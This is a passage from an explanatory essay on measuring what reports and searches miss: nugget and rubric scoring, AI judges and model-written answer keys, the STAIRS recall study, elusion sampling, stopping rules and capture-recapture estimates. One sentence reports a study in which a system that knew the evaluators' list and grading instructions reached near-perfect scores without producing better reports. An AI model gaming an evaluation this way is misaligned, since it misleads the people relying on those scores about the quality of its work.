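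Even this comparison understates how hard it is to check a due-diligence report. A medical note should contain most of the important facts from one conversation, but a due-diligence report rightly leaves out nearly everything in a data room. Almost every closed check would therefore find the fact absent, and the result would depend on whether the system could tell which absences mattered. In the medical test, the false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 35.7% when Fox and colleagues flagged missing supporting facts as well as critical ones.

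The judge also had the whole source in the transcript. An AI reviewer that receives only the pump report and the documents the assistant retrieved can't list a lawsuit that the assistant never found, which is the same limit that Wu's audit has.

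## Scoring a report against a list of what it should contain

The step-by-step method in the medical test began with a list of what the note should contain. A buyer can have someone prepare a similar list for the pump report, using the sources rather than the report. Each item becomes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the report give the sum claimed in the patent suit?" A checker can answer it by searching the report's forty pages, without access to the data room. But whoever writes the list still has to know the material, and a report can cover every item and still omit something important that the list also missed.

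### Counting how many people include a fact

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed the Pyramid method, which takes its list from summaries by several people. Annotators split the summaries into facts no longer than a clause and match the facts that mean the same. The weight of a fact is the number of summaries that contain it. In one set of articles on the Lockerbie bombing, all four summaries reported that two Libyans had been accused (weight 4), and three dated the indictment to 1991 (weight 3). The score of a new summary is

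*P* = *D* / Max,

where *D* is the total weight of its facts and Max is the highest total that a summary with the same number of facts could reach. A fact that is not on the list has a weight of zero.

Suppose four advisers each summarize the pump maker's data room. All four mention the company's revenue and its dependence on one customer. Three mention a loan that falls due next year, two mention the patent suit, and one mentions the office lease. The weights are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 14.

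| Facts in the report | *D* | Max | Pyramid score | Share of the list's total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, customer, loan, lease | 12 | 13 | 92% | 86% |
| Revenue, customer, patent suit, lease | 11 | 13 | 85% | 79% |
| Revenue only | 4 | 4 | 100% | 29% |
| Revenue, customer, loan, lease, and a river that is undermining the factory | 12 | 14 | 86% | 86% |

The report without the lawsuit scores higher than the report without the loan, because only two advisers mentioned the lawsuit. A fact's weight is the number of people who chose it, which can differ from how much the fact matters to the price. A report that gives only the revenue gets full marks, because the formula compares it with other one-fact reports. This problem matters less for the 100-word summaries that Nenkova and Passonneau scored, and dividing by the weight of the whole list prevents it. In the last row, the author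 found a danger that all four advisers missed, and the Pyramid score drops from 92% to 86%.

The list also depends on how many people contribute to it. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 separate facts in four summaries and about 60 in ten, so four people left out at least a third of what ten people included. One summary of articles about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a list from three other summaries, but 0.52 against a list from nine. Four facts missing from the summary, including the collapse of the airline's rescue talks with Cathay Pacific, had high weights in the list from nine but low weights in the list from three.

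Nenkova and Passonneau recommend building the list from four or five reference summaries, because with that many, a clearly better summary almost never scored below a worse one. That is enough for ranking summaries, but it doesn't show that the list contains everything important.

### Vital facts

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public tests of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST, has scored answers against lists of facts, called "nuggets", since 2003. An assessor reads the documents judged relevant to a question, lists the facts that an answer could contain, and marks each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is welcome but not required. For the 2024 tests, the main score in *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) is the share of vital facts that an answer fully contains.

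This lets an assessor mark the lawsuit as vital even if nobody else thought of it. But the score depends heavily on individual labels. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) call the distinction between vital and okay a source of instability. Of the 75 questions in the 2005 tests, 5 had only one vital fact and 16 had two. With one vital fact, an answer's score on vital facts can only be 0% or 100%. Dang and Lin, in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, found that combining several assessors' judgments of importance made scores more stable. Assessors may also disagree about what to put on the list, which *QAPyramid* (2024) describes as a threat to reproducibility.

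In 2024, NIST's assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list of up to 20 facts, and about one hour to edit a draft by GPT-4o. In the fully automatic version, nobody edits the draft. GPT-4o proposes up to 30 facts and the program keeps the top 20, occasionally discarding some that GPT-4o labeled vital.

Pradeep and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Over a whole set of questions, the fully automatic scores ranked the systems much as human assessors did with the edited lists (τ = 0.89). When systems were ranked on each question separately, τ averaged 0.49. That average rose to 0.66 when the program used the human-edited lists and only matched facts to answers. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic version is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers, which is the task a buyer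 with one report faces.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz recommends the same division of labor, in which people decide what matters and models do the matching. Dietz warns that other arrangements can anchor experts to a model's suggestions, which they then approve without much thought. NIST's assessors spent an hour on each draft, which suggests that they did more than approve it.

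### Rubrics based on expert reports

A rubric for a research report needs to cover analysis as well as facts, because the report has to compare and explain things. Experts can write a rubric for each request, or a researcher can extract one from an expert's report on the same subject. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. Language models then identified the questions that recurred within each type.

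One recurring question about oil and gas producers is what gives a company an advantage over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. The rubric divides this question into required results, and each result into yes-or-no checks. To pass the checks for the comparison with competitors, a report must name them and give comparable figures. A report that uses an industry average instead gets no credit for that result.

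On average, a single expert report covered only about half of the questions for its type (the median across types was 54%). Three reports together covered 79%, and ten covered 96%. These percentages are based on RubricAtlas's own list, which excludes most questions that fewer than three reports addressed, so ten reports could still miss a rare but decisive question.

The choice of source also changes the scores. When Wang and colleagues graded AI agents only on the questions that one expert report covered, the agents' scores rose by an average of 10.5 points, partly because single reports contain a larger share of common questions, on which the agents do better. The agents' ranking changed considerably too (τ = 0.60).

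RubricAtlas reverses the Pyramid method's weighting. A question counts double if only a minority of the expert reports address it, because the researchers kept such questions for their analytical depth. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of ten agents under this weighting, but GLM-5.3 ranked first when only questions addressed by a majority of the reports counted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that how often a question recurs doesn't measure its importance and that the weights are a design choice.

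Specific checks make graders more consistent. Two AI judges agreed on 85.4% of more than 81,000 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. When the same judges looked for general flaws, such as overstated causal claims, the median kappa was 0.16. Differences in the task and in the judges' settings may explain part of that gap. One judge scored reports 8 points lower on average, but the two ranked the agents similarly (τ = 0.87). The first author, a finance graduate student, answered 300 of the checks without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with one judge on 74% of them and with the other on 72%. Those 300 were chosen to include many checks on which the judges disagreed.

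Wang and colleagues then deleted every passage that answered a particular question. The average score on that question, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores barely changed on questions whose answers used none of the deleted text. AI judges can therefore notice a large omission when they check for it against a list, though this is easier than the medical test, where a single fact was missing.

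### The references of published surveys

A literature survey's references can serve as the list. ReportBench, whose results appear above, uses the references of 100 surveys this way. This saves work because the survey's authors have already done the searching. But the list contains only documents, so a report can get credit for citing a paper while leaving out its main finding. The survey's authors may also have missed relevant papers, and their list can't include anything published later. A report that cites one of those papers will look less precise because the paper isn't on the list.

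If a reference list is incomplete, correct answers can be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues asked models for every word with a given meaning and graded the answers against WordNet, a database of English words. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, found 58% of WordNet's synonyms, compared with 23% for the smallest, with 3 billion. But its precision, the share of its answers that matched WordNet's, was lower (13% compared with 15%). WordNet lacks some synonyms, so some of the larger model's "wrong" answers were probably correct, and Chen and colleagues treat the precision figures as lower bounds.

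### When a language model writes the list

Writing the list takes the most work, so developers increasingly leave it to a language model. Chen and colleagues compared how well models list items with how well they judge single items. They showed each model 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model had to list every word that fit, and in the other it answered yes or no for one word at a time. The table gives F1 scores.

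| Model | Listing all the words that fit | Judging one word at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 25.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 48.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 67.3% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 88.1% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 96.4% | 99.9% |

Every model was better at judging than at listing, but reasoning removed nearly all of the difference, presumably because the model could apply the rule to each word before answering. Writing the rule as a short program also worked, and even the smallest Qwen model's programs had an F1 of 99.9%.

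Both remedies need a rule that a computer can apply, and "material to the buyer" is not one. A closer comparison is the experiment in which models wrote tests for computer programs from plain-language descriptions. On one benchmark, only 19% to 42% of the correct programs passed the Qwen models' tests, often because the tests checked for the wrong result or for something the description never mentioned. With reasoning, the F1 of Opus 4.8's tests rose from 65.0% to 86.4%, still below the 96.0% the model reached when judging programs directly. GPT-5.1's tests did not improve with reasoning.

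A rubric can also demand things that a good report doesn't need. Chen and colleagues partly fixed the same problem in software testing by discarding any set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. This cut wrongful rejections from 58–92% to about 5%, but it also removed most of the tests. A buyer could similarly try a rubric on a trusted report from an earlier deal. That might reveal an unreasonable requirement, but it wouldn't reveal a missing one if the earlier report had the same gap.

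### When a language model reviews the list

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could correct a faulty list. They took sets of synonyms from WordNet and either added two wrong words or removed two right ones, then asked models which words to remove or add. Two smaller Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words, but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of 5.5 unsupported additions for each list that was already complete, compared with about one for the smaller models.

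GPT-5.1 seemed to do much better in a version where it could see all 15 candidate words and the rule, but it also proposed changes to many correct lists. It proposed removing planted extras 94% of the time, compared with removals for 64% of correct lists. It proposed adding missing words 64% of the time, compared with additions for 54% of correct lists. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a difference of 30 points for extras and 9 points for omissions, and the 9 points could be chance.

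Sampling more answers from the same model didn't solve the problem either. When Chen and colleagues merged ten attempts at a list, the result contained at most 55% of the right items. After the model filtered the merged list, it was no better overall than a single attempt.

The same kind of error appeared in a deployed system that had produced 43,227 scored questions for schools. Fill-in questions need an answer key that lists every acceptable answer. Among the fill-in questions that failed a quality check, an AI evaluator attributed 316 failures to missing answers in the key and 33 to wrong ones. Over rounds of AI review, wrong entries in the keys had become rarer and omissions more common. These counts are only a rough indication, because when the evaluator graded such questions again, it repeated only 25% of its failing verdicts.

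An incomplete list does more damage when developers use it as a reward in training. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to name a number that met a rule, using either a complete key or one written by another model. The model-written key contained about 93% of the right answers, and training with it led to 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the complete key. For synonyms, where the model-written key contained only about half of WordNet's answers, the gap was 18.5 points, though part of that may reflect omissions in WordNet itself.

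### Authors who know the list

Giving the author a list in advance can improve a report. A buyer's lawyer might send an adviser a list of subjects to cover, and an AI assistant can draft its own, as the system in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does to guide its writing. But the list then loses much of its value as a test. If a report covers 19 of 20 subjects on a list that its author never saw, the author was probably thorough about other subjects too, but the same score is only weak evidence of that if the author had the list. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a system that knew the evaluators' list and grading instructions could reach near-perfect scores without a clear improvement in its reports.

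### A new question needs a new list

A benchmark can use a fixed list because somebody has already studied the sources for each question. Nobody has done this for the pump maker, and if the buyer had a complete list of the material facts, the buyer would have little need for the report.

The rubrics in RubricAtlas can be applied to companies the researchers never studied, provided they belong to one of the company types it covers. This is possible because Wang and colleagues removed requirements specific to one company. A rubric for industrial manufacturers could include a check for whether the report discusses litigation, which the forty-page pump report would fail, but not a requirement to mention the $30 million patent suit.

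Suppose the author then adds a paragraph about an old dispute with a supplier. The report now passes the check because it discusses litigation, but it still doesn't mention the patent suit. The buyer could instead ask "Does the report describe every material lawsuit?", but this is no longer a closed check, because answering it means searching for lawsuits that the report doesn't mention.

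## Estimating how much was missed by sampling the unused material

The buyer can test a search without knowing in advance what it should have found. Someone reads a random sample of the documents that the search did not return and uses the number of relevant ones to estimate how many the search missed. Lawyers particularly need such estimates because a lawsuit can involve hundreds of thousands of pages, and a well-known early study found that lawyers' own impressions of a search could be badly wrong.

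### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

In the 1970s, San Francisco sued the companies building its BART rail system over delays and cost overruns. To prepare for the $237 million case, one defendant put just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) into STAIRS, an IBM system that finds every document containing chosen words. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) measured how much of the relevant material the company's lawyers could find with it.

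The two lawyers leading the defense wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyer who wrote each request graded the results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could have the paralegals search again. The lawyers had decided they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

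Blair and Maron calculated scores for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, 79% of the documents a search returned were relevant, but the search found only 20% of the relevant documents in the collection. This second percentage, called recall, ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one of the 40 searches reached 75%.

The searches failed largely because people had used unexpected words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but people who were perhaps to blame for it wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, Blair and Maron started from the phrase "trap correction" and discovered that in other documents people called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". They stopped after a 40-hour week of searching, with no reason to think they had found every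 name.

Blair explains in *STAIRS Redux* (1996) that the lawyers and paralegals had spent a year choosing the documents for the collection, so they had seen all of them before. They remembered the gist of a document but not its wording. Blair also cites the information scientist Don Swanson, who had warned of a "fallacy of abundance", in which finding a lot of material creates the illusion that little remains hidden.

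### Where Blair and Maron looked for missed documents

Most requests had 100 to 200 relevant documents, which is at most half a percent of the collection. When Blair and Maron took a random sample from the whole collection, they found no relevant documents that the searches had missed. They therefore concentrated on parts of the collection that were likely to contain missed documents.

A search for documents that contain all four of the words "pump", "valve", "patent" and "complaint" will miss a document that has the first three but says "lawsuit" instead of "complaint". Blair and Maron formed a separate set for each way in which a document could contain some of the words but not all. Four words give 14 such sets, of which four lack one word, six lack two and four lack three. They also widened the sets with synonyms. They took random samples from the sets and had the lawyers grade the sampled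 documents, without telling them that these came from outside their search results.

If a search had found 30 relevant documents, and the lawyer judged 12 of 100 documents sampled from a set of 1,000 unretrieved ones to be relevant, the set would contain about 120 relevant documents. Recall would be at most about 30/(30 + 120), or 20%, because the search might also have missed relevant documents outside the set. Blair and Maron's average of 20% is a maximum for the same reason.

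Sampling the most promising places can therefore show that a search was poor, but not that it was good. An evaluator who makes little effort to find missed documents will get a high estimate of recall, and Blair writes that "a sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations." Blair and Maron's own study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

### Salton's objection

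In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), the computer scientist Gerard Salton disputed what followed from these figures. He took Blair and Maron to be recommending that people index documents by subject instead, and objected that they had not compared the two methods. He also considered 20% recall typical, or even good, at such high precision. Searchers can usually find more by asking broader questions, but they also get more irrelevant results. In a 1960s test of Medlars, a medical database indexed by experts, narrow searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, while broad ones had 89% recall and 20% precision. In a test on 44,000 NASA documents, searching the words of titles and abstracts found 78% of the relevant items, compared with 56% for subject terms that people had assigned.

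Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, followed Swanson in arguing that the Medlars test used a biased method to estimate recall. Ten years later, Blair conceded that the STAIRS study had made no comparison with manual indexing, but doubted that indexing would have done much worse. Manual indexing was also cheaper at the time, when typing a document into STAIRS cost $26.

Salton had a good point about the missing comparison. But the dispute was about which kind of search system is better, and it doesn't affect the finding that matters most to a buyer. Experienced lawyers who knew the case and could search for as long as they liked stopped when they had found about 20% of the relevant documents, believing they had at least 75%.

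### The elusion test

Legal teams now often use technology-assisted review. Software ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant, people review the top batch, and the software learns from their decisions and ranks the rest again. Researchers doing systematic reviews use similar software to screen studies. In both cases the team eventually stops reviewing and leaves the rest unread.

Elusion is the share of these unused documents that are relevant. To estimate it, a reviewer reads a random sample of them. If the search found *F* relevant documents and left *U* unused, and the reviewer finds *x* relevant ones in a sample of *n*, then

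missed documents ≈ *U* × *x*/*n*  and  recall ≈ *F* / (*F* + *U* × *x*/*n*).

If the reviewer finds no relevant documents in the sample, the estimate is that nothing is missing, which is too optimistic. A more cautious approach is to calculate an upper limit on elusion, the share of unused documents that are relevant. If this share is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains no relevant ones is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a reviewer who finds none can be 95% confident that elusion is no more than about 3/*n*.

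For example, suppose a search found 900 relevant documents and left 90,000 unused, and a reviewer finds nothing relevant in a sample of 1,500 unused documents. Elusion is then at most about 3/1,500, or 0.2%, so up to 180 relevant documents may remain. Recall is at least about 900/1,080, or 83%. The table shows how these estimates change if the reviewer finds relevant documents in the sample.

| Relevant documents in the sample of 1,500 | Best estimate of the number missed | Best estimate of recall | Upper limit on the number missed (95% confidence) | Lower limit on recall |
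|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 180 | 83% |
| 1 | 60 | 94% | 280 | 76% |
| 2 | 120 | 88% | 380 | 70% |
| 5 | 300 | 75% | 630 | 59% |

Unlike Blair and Maron's method, this gives a minimum for recall, because the sample comes from all the unused documents. But a low elusion rate can be misleading on its own. If the search had found only 90 relevant documents instead of 900, the same sample with no relevant documents would guarantee a recall of only 33%. In the STAIRS collection, a search that found 30 of 150 relevant documents would have missed 120, yet the company could have truthfully reported that 99.7% of the unused documents were irrelevant. A random sample of 400 unused documents would have had a 30% chance of containing none of the 120, so it isn't surprising that Blair and Maron's random check found nothing.

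### Testing until the test succeeds

Teams often use the elusion test to decide when to stop searching for relevant documents. They search until they seem to have found most of them, then sample the rest. If the sample contains nothing relevant, they stop. Otherwise they add the new finds to the software's training data, continue the search and test again later. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) explains that this invalidates the test's statistical guarantee, because the team is more likely to stop when a sample happens to look unusually good.

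Suppose 180 of the 90,000 unused documents are relevant. A single sample of 1,500 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. But a team that takes up to five new samples, while barely improving the search in between, has about a 23% chance of getting one with no relevant documents. If the team reports only the last sample, readers will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

The same problem arises when a team tracks its progress against a single sample. Lewis and colleagues describe a large collection in which every document is relevant and the team wants to find half of them. The team marks ten documents at random beforehand and stops once it has found five of them. On average, it stops at a recall of 5/11, or about 45%, which is below its 50% target.

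### Stopping when all ten marked documents turn up

The target rule avoids this problem by fixing in advance exactly what will end the search. The researchers Cormack and Grossman proposed it for technology-assisted review, and it works as follows:

1. A reviewer reads documents from the collection at random until ten of them are relevant.
2. The reviewer keeps these ten secret from the people and software doing the search.
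3. The search continues until it has found all ten independently.

The search could stop before reaching 70% recall only if all ten marked documents were among the first 70% of the relevant documents it found. Since the reviewer chose the ten at random, the chance of this is about 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The reviewer can therefore be more than 95% confident that recall is at least 70%. Lewis and colleagues point out that the rule guarantees slightly more than 74% recall at 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 is just under 5%. Nine marked documents would be enough for 70% recall at that confidence level.

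The main weakness of the rule is that the search can't stop until it finds the last of the ten documents. If the reviewer mistakenly marked an irrelevant document as relevant, the search might have to go through most of the collection to find it. Even without a mistake, the search usually goes well beyond 74% recall, because at 90% recall there is only a 35% chance that it has found all ten.

Lewis and colleagues generalized the rule so that a search can stop before it has found every marked document. Each row of the table gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

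| Relevant documents marked at random | Number the search must find before it stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

Marking more documents takes more work at the start but often saves more later. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews on nine subjects, repeating each with 100 different samples. For one subject, the longest review with 14 marked documents took 14 times as much work as the longest one with 30. The exception was news about Algeria, a subject so rare that a reviewer had to read an average of 410 irrelevant documents to find each relevant one. For that subject, the smallest sample led to the least work overall.

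### Stopping without a random sample

Relevant documents are often too rare for sampling to be practical. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires a sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the reviewer has to read about 38,500 documents to find that many. For a typical request in the STAIRS study, with about 150 relevant documents in total, the sample would have to include roughly 70% of the collection.

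Many teams therefore use heuristic rules, which rely only on the documents they are reviewing anyway. The simplest is to stop after a fixed number of batches. Another is to stop when recent batches contain few relevant documents. If only one document in 200 is relevant, the team has to read about 200 to find the next one, and may decide that this isn't worth the effort. With the "knee method", the team looks for a bend in the graph of relevant documents found against documents read. Once the team has found 150 relevant documents, it stops when documents before the bend were at least six times as likely to be relevant as those after it.

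Some heuristics look more scientific than they are. A random sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" on this number among legal teams. One rule stops the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found, but the documents reviewed this way are not a random sample. Even with a random sample, a margin of two percentage points would be too wide for the STAIRS collection, where it amounts to 800 documents, several times the number relevant to a typical request.

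A sample-based rule can give a guarantee, whereas a heuristic rule depends on the review following a familiar pattern. A search's yield can fall either because few relevant documents remain or because the search terms don't match the rest. Someone who searched the STAIRS collection for "accident" would have stopped finding new documents while dozens about the "unfortunate situation" remained.

Yang and colleagues propose two heuristics that use the software's predictions. The software gives every document a probability of being relevant, and the sum of these probabilities is an estimate of the number of relevant documents. If 90,000 unread documents have an average probability of 0.2%, an estimated 180 of them are relevant. Estimated recall is the sum for the documents already reviewed divided by the sum for the whole collection. This requires no extra review and lets the team choose any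 recall target, but it assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If the software doesn't recognize a certain kind of relevant document, it will give those documents low probabilities and underestimate how many of them it has missed.

A third group of rules changes the search itself, for example by switching to reading documents at random near the end. This lets reviewers estimate recall but makes the search less efficient, and commercial review software may not allow the change.

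The choice of stopping rule can matter to the other side in a lawsuit or to a regulator, because they have to accept a search they didn't carry out. As of 2021, the US Justice Department Antitrust Division's model agreement on document-review software covered only reviews in which the team first trains the software and then reviews the documents it selects. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the lack of statistically valid stopping rules for reviews in which training and reading continue together, and they meant their rule to fill that gap.

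### When a language model reads the documents

These calculations also apply when a language model reads every file and decides which are relevant. Suppose a data room has 40,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and the model matches GPT-6 Luna's 81% recall and 43.5% precision in *MExAS*. It would reject about 38,100 documents, including about 190 relevant ones. A random sample of 1,500 rejected documents would probably contain seven or eight of these, enough to show the buyer that the model had missed a substantial number.

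The sample has to come from all the material that nobody will read. If a keyword filter removes half of the data room before the model sees it, a sample of the model's rejections measures the model's mistakes but not the filter's.

Someone other than the model also has to judge the sample, because a model that rejected a document once is likely to reject it again, just as the AI judges in the medical test tended to miss the same fact repeatedly. A person who sees the model's verdict may agree with it for that reason alone, so it is better to hide the verdict, as Blair and Maron did by mixing sampled documents with search results.

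Rewriting a language model's prompt takes only minutes, which makes it especially easy to repeat a test until it succeeds. If a team tries ten prompts on the same sample and keeps the one with the highest recall, part of the apparent improvement will be luck and may vanish on new documents, as it did for a rewritten prompt in the medical test. The team can avoid this by settling on a prompt before testing it once on a new sample. If that sample contains 50 relevant documents and the model finds at least 45, the team can be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%, as in the table above.

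### Mistakes in judging the sample

All of these methods assume that the reviewer judges the sample correctly. Suppose a reviewer recognizes only 80% of relevant documents and finds none in a sample of 1,500. That result is as informative as finding none in a perfect reading of 1,200 documents, so the upper limit on missed documents rises from 180 to 225, and the lower limit on recall falls from 83% to 80%.

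Wrongly marking irrelevant documents as relevant can distort the estimate more than the opposite mistake, because nearly all the documents in the sample are irrelevant. If the search missed nothing but the reviewer wrongly marks 0.5% of irrelevant documents as relevant, the sample will seem to contain seven or eight missed documents. The team would then estimate that it had missed 450 documents and that its recall was 67%, when it was really 100%.

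How common such mistakes are depends on the reviewers and the question. The STAIRS lawyers, who were judging whether documents were useful for their own case, graded some sets more than once without realizing it and never changed a verdict from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. But Salton quotes an estimate that two scientists or engineers who judge the same documents for relevance may agree on no more than 60% of them.

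### One document that decides the case

Recall counts every relevant document equally, but the STAIRS lawyers wanted 75% of the relevant documents and all of the vital ones. Blair calculated that their searches had found an average of 48.2% of the vital documents, a higher share than for relevant documents in general. This figure leaves out 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the samples contained a vital document. If each of those requests had one that both missed, the average would be 32.6%.

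For the buyer of the pump maker, the vital document is the complaint in the patent suit. If it is among 90,000 unused documents, a random sample of 1,500 has only a 1.7% chance of including it. The elusion test could therefore find nothing relevant and guarantee a recall of 83% even though the search missed the one document that would change the price. The same problem arose with the single material document among the 40,000 in the earlier example.

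Counting only vital documents doesn't solve the problem. If the search found five vital documents and the sample contained none, there could still be up to 180 among the unused documents. The guaranteed recall of vital documents would be 5/185, or less than 3%. The target rule would require ten vital documents, and there may not be that many. Random sampling is much better at detecting that a search has missed a whole category of documents than at finding a single important one. To find a single document, the buyer would do better to follow Blair and Maron and look where it is likely to be, for example among files that mention the pump's valve but not the word "patent".

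### Collections without a list

Random sampling also requires a list of documents to draw from, which the open web does not have. If an assistant logs the pages it retrieves, the buyer can sample the ones it rejected, but this tests only the assistant's judgment of those pages. The overlap between two independent searches can give a rough idea of how many relevant pages neither search returned.

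## Repeating the search with a second, independent searcher

Unlike random sampling, repeating a search works even on the open web. If a second adviser looks for lawsuits against the pump maker and finds the patent complaint, the buyer knows the report left it out. If the second adviser finds nothing new, the result is harder to interpret, because both advisers may tend to miss the same documents.

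### Two people who screen the same studies

Teams that write systematic reviews usually have two people screen the results of a database search. Each reads the titles and abstracts without seeing the other's decisions, and then they discuss their disagreements. Researchers often write that one screener misses 13% of the relevant studies and two screeners together miss 3%.

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which 280 participants made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews, using the online platform Cochrane Crowd. Single screeners missed an average of 13.4% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed 2.5%. If the members of a pair made mistakes independently, both would miss a study 13.4% × 13.4% = 1.8% of the time. The slightly higher 2.5% could mean that some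 abstracts misled everyone, but the difference is within the margin of error. Pairs also let through 31% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 21% for single screeners.

*The emergence of Large Language Models (LLM) as a tool* (Scherbakov, Hubig and colleagues, 2024) reports these averages as maximums, "as many as" 13% and "as much as" 3%. The averages are also easy to confuse with the 3% and 13% in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019), which are the median miss rates of experienced and less experienced reviewers, respectively, who screened alone.

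One person's rate can be much worse. In the 23 single screenings that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected, the share of missed studies ranged from 0% to 58%. The 58% came from a less experienced reviewer who missed 11 of the 19 studies in one review. That person screened three reviews, and the studies they missed would have substantially changed the findings of all three.

A second screener helps less when a study's title and abstract are uninformative. Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, describe a review in which pairs of screeners wrongly rejected 11 of 134 eligible publications for this reason. The team recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the studies it had included. A third person reading the same abstracts might well have rejected them again.

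### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and making a second catch. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for documents.

Suppose one search finds *n*₁ relevant documents, another finds *n*₂, and *m* documents appear in both. The second search has found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the documents that the first one found. If it is just as good at finding the other relevant documents, it has found about the same share of all *N* of them. So *n*₂/*N* ≈ *m*/*n*₁, which gives

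*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

For example, if the searches find 80 and 60 documents with 48 in common, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. Together they found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so about 8 are still missing.

The formula assumes that a document the first search missed is no harder than the others for the second search to find. This assumption is often wrong, because a scanned complaint or one that names only a subsidiary is hard for anyone to find. The table shows how this affects the estimate.

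| The relevant documents | First search | Second search | In both | Estimated number missing | Actual number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all equally easy to find | 80 | 60 | 48 | 8 | 8 |
| 50 easy ones (each search finds 90%) and 50 hard ones (each finds 30%) | 60 | 60 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| 100 as in the first row, plus 50 that neither search can read | 80 | 60 | 48 | 8 | 58 |

In the second row, the searches overlap mostly on easy documents, so they look more thorough than they are. The first and last rows have identical search results, so no calculation based on those results could distinguish the two rows.

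The estimate can also be too high. If one adviser searches American court records and the other searches German ones, their lists will share few lawsuits, even if each adviser finds nearly all the lawsuits in one country.

### Tests on published reviews

*Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applied the formula to clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, comparing a search of the medical database Medline with a hand search of about ten years of issues. *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches* (Airey, Spoor and colleagues) reports that 115 trials turned up in both searches, 35 only in Medline and 8 only in the hand search. The estimated total is 150 × 123 / 115, or about 160, which suggests that the two searches together missed only two or three trials.

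This case was favorable because the two methods failed for different reasons. The hand searchers overlooked articles, while Medline had indexed some trials badly. Two searches of similar databases with similar terms are less independent.

Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, show how unstable the estimate can be. After searching two databases for articles about the quality of trauma care, they had 174 worth reading in full, and the method estimated a total of 186 (95% confidence interval 180 to 194). A third database brought the number found to 186, but the estimate rose to 236 (211 to 284), and the two intervals don't overlap. If the second estimate was right, a team that trusted the first would have stopped with about 50 articles still missing. The estimates were much steadier for the 40 articles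 that met the review's final criteria, at 42 and then 43.

With more than two searches, researchers use statistical models that allow for some dependence between the searches, but the estimated number of missing articles then depends on the model. For one review, *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches* (2011) estimated 82 missing articles with a model that the researchers selected by hand and 127 with one that a program selected.

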